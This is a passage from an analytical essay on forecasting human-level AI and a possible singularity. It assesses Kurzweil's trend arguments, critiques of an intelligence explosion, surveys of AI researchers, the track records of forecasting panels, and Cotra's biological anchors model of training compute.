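It isn't clear what counts as a step. The telegraph, the telephone and the internet could be one step or three. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, dates the adoption of electricity to the 1880s–1920s and of computing to the 1960s–2000s, about 40 years each. If these are consecutive steps, *r* is one and the series has no end date.

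The assumption of a fixed fraction matters too. Ord describes a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers that they improve. Every doubling of computer speed makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the series is 2 + 1 + ½ + …, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. But steps can keep shrinking towards zero without ever adding up to a finite total. Compare these two series:

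- 40, 20, 10, 5, … years, where each step takes half as long as the last. The total is 80 years.
- 40, 20, 13.3, 10, … years, where the *n*th step takes 40/*n* years. The total has no limit. A hundred steps take about 207 years, and the series still continues.

Two series of steps can both begin with 40 years and then 20, even though one ends 20 years later and the other never ends. Someone who had seen only the first two steps could not tell which series they were in. Ord proves more generally that, outside the simplest models, no finite record of past progress can show whether growth will reach a singularity.

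### Selective milestones

Kurzweil applies his law to far more than computing. He lists milestones from the first living cells to the World Wide Web and finds that the gaps between them keep shrinking. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the 21st century will therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

*Machines of Loving Grace* argues that Kurzweil's milestones get closer together toward the present because of the way people remember history. People know the recent past in detail and the distant past only by a few large events, so almost any list of milestones gets sparser as it goes back. Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway. Most of his biological milestones lie on the path that led to humans, although evolution was not directed toward them.

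Kurzweil answers the charge that he picked convenient events by pointing to lists of milestones from fifteen other sources, in which he found the same trend. This makes a personal bias less likely, but the sources could still share a bias because they all look back from roughly the same time. Someone who compiled such a list in 1800 would probably have found events crowding towards 1800.

The objection undermines the general law of accelerating returns and any attempt to estimate *r* from a list of great inventions. It doesn't apply to the price of computing, which people can measure without deciding which inventions were important.

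### When the next S-curve does not come

Critics of Kurzweil often point out that every exponential trend ends. He agrees, and says that a new technology then takes over. They disagree about whether one will always arrive in time.

Sometimes no new technology arrives to continue an exponential trend. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the example of the top speed of human travel. For thousands of years, this was the speed of a horse. Then trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets raised it exponentially for more than a century. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour, and the record has barely changed since. A forecaster in 1969 could have drawn an impressive curve through five successive means of transport, as many as the computing technologies on Kurzweil's graph, but a forecast based on it would have failed immediately.

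The record for chips is mixed. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to replace flat silicon chips. Nanotube computers have not arrived, but manufacturers now stack silicon transistors in layers. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who co-invented the standard modern transistor, told the chapter's author that the number of transistors in a package was still growing exponentially, while the cost of each transistor had risen in the most recent generations.

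Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) apply the S-curve to AI itself in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using data from the organisation METR. METR measures AI by how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks it can complete, and had found that this time doubled every seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same 15 leading models and found that its turning point was 6 June 2025, already in the past.

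Their curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, but it had an extra adjustable constant, and the two groups minimised different kinds of error. It also implied a ceiling of only a few hours, because an S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the turning point. But by late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

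A more elaborate model by Ge and colleagues, which is harder to dismiss, represents ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that a product of many staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time and then flatten after its last turning point. This is close to Kurzweil's picture of successive technologies, except that they don't assume another breakthrough will come. Past data can't show whether breakthroughs are about to stop, because the curve so far would look much the same either way. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

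Self-improving AI might produce its own breakthroughs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that this could make growth faster than exponential, but adds that growth rates typically fall long before a singularity, so growth again follows an S-curve.

### Walsh's and Thorstad's doubts about a runaway

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted that superhuman AI was just 30 or 40 years away. He doubts only the runaway growth that is supposed to follow. Several of his arguments have reasonable replies:

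- **Speed is not intelligence.** A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. But faster computers have done more than speed up existing programs. As Walsh himself says, recent advances came largely from bigger networks and more data, and these need more computing power.
- **Human intelligence is not a special threshold.** There is no reason for a runaway to begin exactly when machines match humans. This is a good objection to treating 2029 as the start of an explosion. However, the argument for an explosion needs only some level at which AI becomes good enough at AI research, and Walsh accepts that such a level may exist.
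- **Doing a task well is different from improving how one learns.** Walsh considers this one of the strongest arguments and observed in 2016 that deep learning had not improved itself. That has changed. Ord lists cases in which AI found a faster way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. What remains uncertain is how much such work speeds up progress.
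- **Intelligence may have limits.** Some problems are too hard for any computer, however much it improves. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are near the limit, or that the limit is far above them. If it is far above, it would determine where growth ends but would have little effect on when it begins.

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and asks what evidence there is that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs many excellent reasons and that its defenders offer few. Chalmers, for example, supports the proportionality thesis only by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. The difference in their design ability was relatively small, Chalmers argues, but Turing could design a computer while the average human could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest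 days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that the pattern will last through many rounds of self-improvement. He also objects that Bostrom's model ignores the rising research effort behind Moore's law.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but it would be strange to say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

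Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a steady rise in a program's rating means that its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but gives Kurzweil little support, because nobody has shown which scale measures the ability to design better AI.

Walsh and Thorstad give little reason to doubt that AI could match humans by 2029. Their arguments count mainly against the rapid growth after that, which the 2045 singularity forecast depends on.

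### Layers that still take years

The infrastructure that gives AI developers a head start can also slow them down. To use ten times more computing power, a laboratory needs more electricity, chips and buildings. Thorstad finds it implausible that mining materials, constructing factories and generating large amounts of energy could all become thousands of times faster overnight. If a tenth of the time a process takes can't be shortened, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest speeds up.

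Suppose the next big increase in computing takes five years, two for design and three for construction. If AI reduced the design time to zero, the increase would still take three years. Better AI could shorten the wait further only by speeding up construction.

Shortages can ease because high prices attract investment and better algorithms get more out of existing chips. AI might also help to run mines and factories. Ord expects feedback loops to get considerably shorter, but by very different amounts. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, a better training method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. He thinks the fast loops would soon run out of improvements if the slow parts stayed the same.

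A minimum step length removes the end date from the geometric series. If *r* is 0.5 but no step can take less than two years, the steps last 40, 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 2, 2, 2 years and so on, and the total grows without limit. Each step could still bring a larger improvement than the last, so progress might be extremely fast. Ord thinks a likely path is exponential growth that speeds up as AI takes over research, settles at a much faster exponential rate and then levels off. On that path, the time a laboratory needs to produce each new generation of AI would be more informative than a singularity date. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report this time.

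## Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters

Kurzweil and Vinge each forecast a date from one trend and their own judgement about where it led. Other researchers ask many people for forecasts and combine the answers. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most respondents share.

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about dates that are often decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, runs panels that also answer questions about the next few years. Some of those questions have resolved, so the panels' forecasts can be compared with what happened.

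### How AI Impacts asks the question

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid respondents to keep participation high. Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 people took part, 15% of those contacted.

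A low response rate biases the result only if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. In one of the checks described in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average researcher. They expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so the combined date is probably a little too late on that account. Opinions can't be checked in the same way, because the views of people who didn't reply are unknown.

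Some other samples were less representative. Müller and Bostrom's survey had 170 respondents, and according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI. People who go to such conferences may well expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed attendees at three conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), and those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general ones.

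Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three estimates of when HLMI will arrive. Half say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three estimates, which produces a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%. It then averages the curves year by year and reports when the average reaches 50%.

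Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 5%. The average is 45%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% some time after 2040. That date doesn't show that two of the researchers are almost sure of opposite outcomes.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a researcher who thinks HLMI may never come. It also supplies probabilities for years the surveys didn't ask about. Half the respondents usually gave no probability for dates more than 50 years away, so a combined date a century from now depends partly on the shape of the curve.

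### A shift of thirteen years

AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The table gives the year when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
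| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The figure of 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years after 2016. The other figures come from Grace and colleagues, who recalculated the older dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys. AI Impacts also invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but this had no notable effect on the answers, so the shift came from researchers changing their minds.

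Researchers changed their forecasts for narrower tasks much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. These tasks were mostly expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, it is odd that a year of surprising progress brought the expected date of human-level AI so much closer but hardly changed the dates for most of the steps towards it.

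Forecasts have also moved much later. Among people who answered both the 2016 survey and the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, the combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 gave 2060, about the same as the original survey. A change of 13 or 14 years is therefore within the range these surveys have produced before, in both directions.

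### How wording changes the date

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation in the 2023 survey is hard to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents to all three surveys put full automation more than 60 years after HLMI.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they suggest several explanations. Before the full automation question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents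 may also have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to.

Even for HLMI alone, forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability within a given number of years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it weights them equally. The published date of 2047 combines results of about 2040 and about 2057.

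This wording effect is larger than the 13-year shift, but it can't have caused the shift, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37. Because a consistent bias can make the forecast dates wrong without hiding a change between surveys, the surveys are better evidence that researchers' expectations have moved than of the year in which HLMI will arrive.

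AI Impacts describes researchers' forecasts as rough estimates that need further analysis, and advises against acting on the exact numbers. It also argues that policymakers who ignore the forecasts have to guess anyway, since any decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone assumes something about the future. This is a fair reason to ask researchers for their views, but a date like 2047 is still too imprecise to serve as a deadline.

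### A mathematics problem expected in about 2054

AI Impacts conducted its next survey, which had 1,580 respondents, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). One question asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to the writer Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

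AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, the month the survey came out. Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Researchers who gave a median of 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible. If they had thought the event equally likely in every year, a median about 30 years away would imply a roughly 4% chance in the first 21 months. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, so even a perfectly calibrated group would expect one or two surprises of this size. The miss is still worse than it looks, because AI Impacts defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, the answer may have been 2025.

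The researchers also got the order wrong. In 2023 they ranked this task last of 39, estimating that AI would take 27 years to do it, ten years longer than it would take to wire a new house. Anyone who used the survey to decide which capabilities to prepare for first would have prepared for this one last.

Hardly anyone else did well on this question. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Experts on one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels came closer, though on an easier question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The experts were right to think this more likely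 than not, and it happened 14 years before the deadline.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in world politics. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants earned rewards both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

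Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or contests. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The table gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes, as published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

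| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. How badly this reflects on them depends on how closely the four questions are connected. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, which would be a severe forecasting failure. But a general improvement in language models raises every score at once. If the four outcomes always occurred together, their joint chance would be that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.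 The real chance is probably nearer the higher figure for each group, so the four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The superforecasters did better on other questions, so the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, the typical individual in either group beat neither of two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, and probably beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

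One reason is that many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A habit of expecting little change may also explain the superforecasters' record on AI, because it works well in world politics, where most predicted upheavals never come, but badly in a field that is changing fast.

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast of the 2024 cost was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The participants also expected machines to capture at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines actually did. So there is no general correction, such as assuming that experts are always too cautious, to apply to their longer-term forecasts.

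Hoping to learn whose long-range views deserve more trust, the institute compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. Good short-range forecasters did not agree about the distant future in this test, which is the best available, although it covered estimates of risk rather than dates.

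More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Scored forecasts build up slowly. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) could use 69 of the 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, and the longest had a horizon of only a little over six years.

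### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Each month it sends questions to AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists give probabilities and explain them in writing. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see who changes their mind.

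Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty that each expert expressed. A single median does not show either source of variation. Most of the forecasts were also far more conservative than the claims by heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

One LEAP question also had a wording problem. It described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would eventually judge each one closest to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first treated the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but the two can differ a lot. Someone who is 70% sure of slow progress, and who expects the panel to agree once the outcome is known, could reasonably answer that 70% of panelists will choose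 it. Someone who is certain that the outcome will be ambiguous and will split the panel could give the same answer. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), describes this as the eighth wave of questions and the first to repeat a question from the opening wave. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the definition of AGI as a system that outperforms experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median forecast was 2050.

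That is three years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, even though HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The LEAP panelists had also seen more than two further years of rapid progress. The two groups consist of different people, and AI Impacts' respondents didn't have to imagine machines beating a top expert. But the two medians are hard to reconcile under any reading of the definitions.

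### Todd's score for eighteen months of forecasts

Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, scored its short-range forecasts and some others in October 2026. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming. METR's task time horizon measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, here at an 80% success rate.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
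|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

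Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, so the typical panelist missed by more. He did not expect FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. He did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

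By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. In the tournament, superforecasters also underestimated AI progress more than experts did. Because the tournament used different questions and mostly earlier outcomes, its agreement makes that part of the ranking more believable.

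Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their forecasts were less accurate for revenue, which reached the predicted levels about half a year early, and least accurate for benchmark scores, which did so years early. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even prove too high. The panel's forecasts for those 18 months would have served a finance ministry well, but would have badly misled an agency that needed to know what the newest models could do.

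Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable given what he knew. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the scale where progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a score rise two points and expects two more will guess far too low.

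### Forecasts that came too early

For decades, the better-known failures were forecasts that put human-level AI too early. In Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study of 95 predictions, the most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and many of those dates had already passed.

People often cite the study for its other finding, that experts do no better than laypeople. Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports that the philosopher Émile Torres questioned the 2023 AI Impacts survey partly because of a 2012 result of this kind. But Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, later found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their own spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert. The study therefore doesn't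 show that expertise is useless. The mistake doesn't affect its finding that many predicted dates passed without human-level AI.

In a later paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Armstrong and Sotala examined a few famous predictions. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence got its name, were among the best-informed people in the world on the subject. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the field's basic problems in a single summer. Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009. Outside assessors judged fewer than half of them true or nearly true, while his own figure was 86%.

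Published predictions are a biased sample, since someone who expects human-level AI in two years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in two hundred. Surveys partly avoid this bias because they include people who would never have published a prediction on their own.

Recent public predictions have often been too early as well. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only one of the five came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.

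This result is harsher than Todd's verdict on company leaders, but the two assessments measure different things. The ledger counts a prediction as missed whether the event happens six months late or never, while Todd measures how late it was. The length of the delay usually matters more to policymakers. The ledger also has only five settled claims, and the site deliberately chooses the most attention-grabbing ones.

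Some forecasts are too vague to score. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next 12 months, and grades them a year later. By Lee's account, two of the previous year's ten were right, five partly right and three wrong. The newest list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, and Lee objects that nobody will be able to say in a year whether that prediction came true.

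### From a missed benchmark to an AGI date

Todd's results tempt one to move every AGI date forward, and there are several reasons for caution.

He served on the panel he scored, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His finding that progress beat expectations favors that view. He reports his own worst forecasts, and he could not easily have misstated the outcomes because benchmark scores and revenues are public. He could more easily have biased the result by choosing which forecasts to discuss. An independent score of every resolved LEAP question would be more convincing.

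The questions are also closely connected, like those in the tournament, because the same models set the records on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, extended the time horizon, and then attracted paying customers. Most of the misses follow from one mistake, not expecting the faster trend to continue. Eighteen months of one trend can't show how long it will last. The world's population, for example, was ahead of von Foerster's curve for thirty years before it fell behind.

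The largest doubt is about what the benchmarks measure. Predictions of human-level AI have mostly been too early, while recent predictions of benchmark scores have been too late. Both errors would be explained if AI passes tests sooner than people expect, but each test requires less of human ability than they assumed. A forecaster could then predict progress on FrontierMath years too late and still be right about AGI. The lack of any large effect on employment fits this explanation.

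In mathematics, at least, a benchmark measured something close to real ability. AI produced original ideas in the same year that it mastered FrontierMath, which consists of hard problems with known answers. Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between the two. Mathematics may be unusual, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. It is still unclear whether the same will happen in fields where feedback is slow and success is hard to define.

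Even someone convinced that LEAP's dates are too late has no good way to correct them. In 2026, the panel's median forecast put AGI 24 years away. If the panelists' waiting times are twice as long as they should be, the date becomes 2038, and if they are four times as long, as Todd's was for FrontierMath, it becomes 2032. If the panel is right about the slower parts of the process, as it was about GDP, the date stays near 2050. The record justifies giving early dates more probability than the panel does, but it doesn't show how much more.

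AI may soon supply many more forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems have likely caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions. A government could then get a new forecast every day at little cost. But ForecastBench can only score questions that resolve, so a high score, like a good human track record, leaves doubt about whether the forecaster can predict AGI dates.

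### Asking about the feedback loop

Several questions in the AI Impacts surveys are about whether AI that does research will greatly speed up progress, the step that forecasters disagree about. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These answers stayed the same even though the expected date of HLMI moved by more than a decade. Most of the researchers who think HLMI is coming sooner have apparently not changed their opinion about what would follow it. The survey's 2047 date for HLMI is therefore not a forecast of when a singularity would happen.

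A pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, three times the earlier speed. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they were given a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

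Unlike a date, this shows a policymaker which observation would change the forecasters' minds and by how much. The forecasters also thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely even with AI that beats researchers at month-long projects, which shows that they expect strong bottlenecks.

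## Forecasts from computing power: the biological anchors model

Forecasters can also calculate a date for human-level AI instead of asking people for one. They estimate how much computing it takes to create such an AI and when someone will be able to afford that much. The best-known example is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 as a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It estimates the necessary computing from biological quantities, such as the number of calculations a brain performs in a lifetime. Its median date was about 2050. Several of the growth rates behind that date can already be compared with what happened.

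### Moravec's supercomputer for 2010

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a simpler forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He used the retina, whose calculations scientists understood unusually well, to estimate that a whole brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. By extrapolating the growth in computer speed, he projected that supercomputers would reach this level by about 2010, so he expected human-level AI around then.

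In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a critique written as imaginary conversations, Yudkowsky (2021) notes that supercomputers reached Moravec's level in 2008. Moravec's hardware forecast was excellent, off by two years after two decades, but human-level AI did not follow. He had assumed that once a computer matched the brain's speed, programmers would soon work out how to make it as intelligent as a human. Kurzweil's date of 2029 also starts from a comparison with the brain's speed.

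Moravec counted only the computing needed to run a mind. A neural network is useless until someone trains it, and training takes far more computing than running it for a few seconds. Cotra's model estimates the computing needed for training.

### Six estimates of the computing needed

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. A transformative model is one that would raise economic growth from 3% a year to roughly 30%. She measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

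Cotra's central estimate of the human brain's computing power is 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumes that an AI model would need ten times as much, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

The computing power needed for training also depends on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months or years for learning new skills as efficiently as a person does. She considered it her biggest source of uncertainty, so she made three anchors for short, medium and long horizons. All three assume that training needs grow with network size as researchers had already observed.

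The other three anchors come more directly from biology:

- **Human lifetime.** A brain that runs for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000, partly because AI needs much more data than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, learned from about a hundred lifetimes of reading.
- **Genome.** The model has only as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It still needs long horizons.
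- **Evolution.** About 10^21 animals are alive at any time, with an average brain like a small worm's, which performs 10^4 FLOP per second. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this adds up to 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
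| Medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (about a year) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime median is ten times higher than the multiplication suggests because Cotra gave no probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27. DeepMind had already used 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She argued that if amounts this small were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

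Cotra chose the weights using her own judgement, and she says other people could reasonably choose different ones. The combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

### From a training cost to a year

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. Its training cost comes from three numbers:

1. Running the model takes 10^16 FLOP for each second of activity at human speed.
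2. A network of that size has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. By Cotra's scaling rule, it needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 training examples, or about 6.5 × 10^14.
3. Each example lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds.

Multiplying them gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her median is lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the assumptions used to turn this cost into a date. The first two are that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. Budgets are assumed to double about every 2.5 years until they reach 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms are assumed to halve the computing required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and the example here uses two years.

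Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At her rate of price decline, it would buy 4 × 10^17 in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26. Better algorithms would by then have reduced the requirement to about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, still about 13 million times what $1 billion would buy. That is a gap of nearly 24 doublings. Falling prices and growing budgets each close 0.4 doublings a year and better algorithms close 0.5, for a total of 1.3, so the gap closes in about 18 years, in 2043.

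Cotra's full model gives later dates because its trends slow as they approach limits. Across all the anchors, it gives an 8% chance that the necessary computing is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Part of the remaining 22% is the chance that even the total computation done by evolution would not be enough, in which case Cotra assumes no transformative AI this century.

### The effect of a tenfold error

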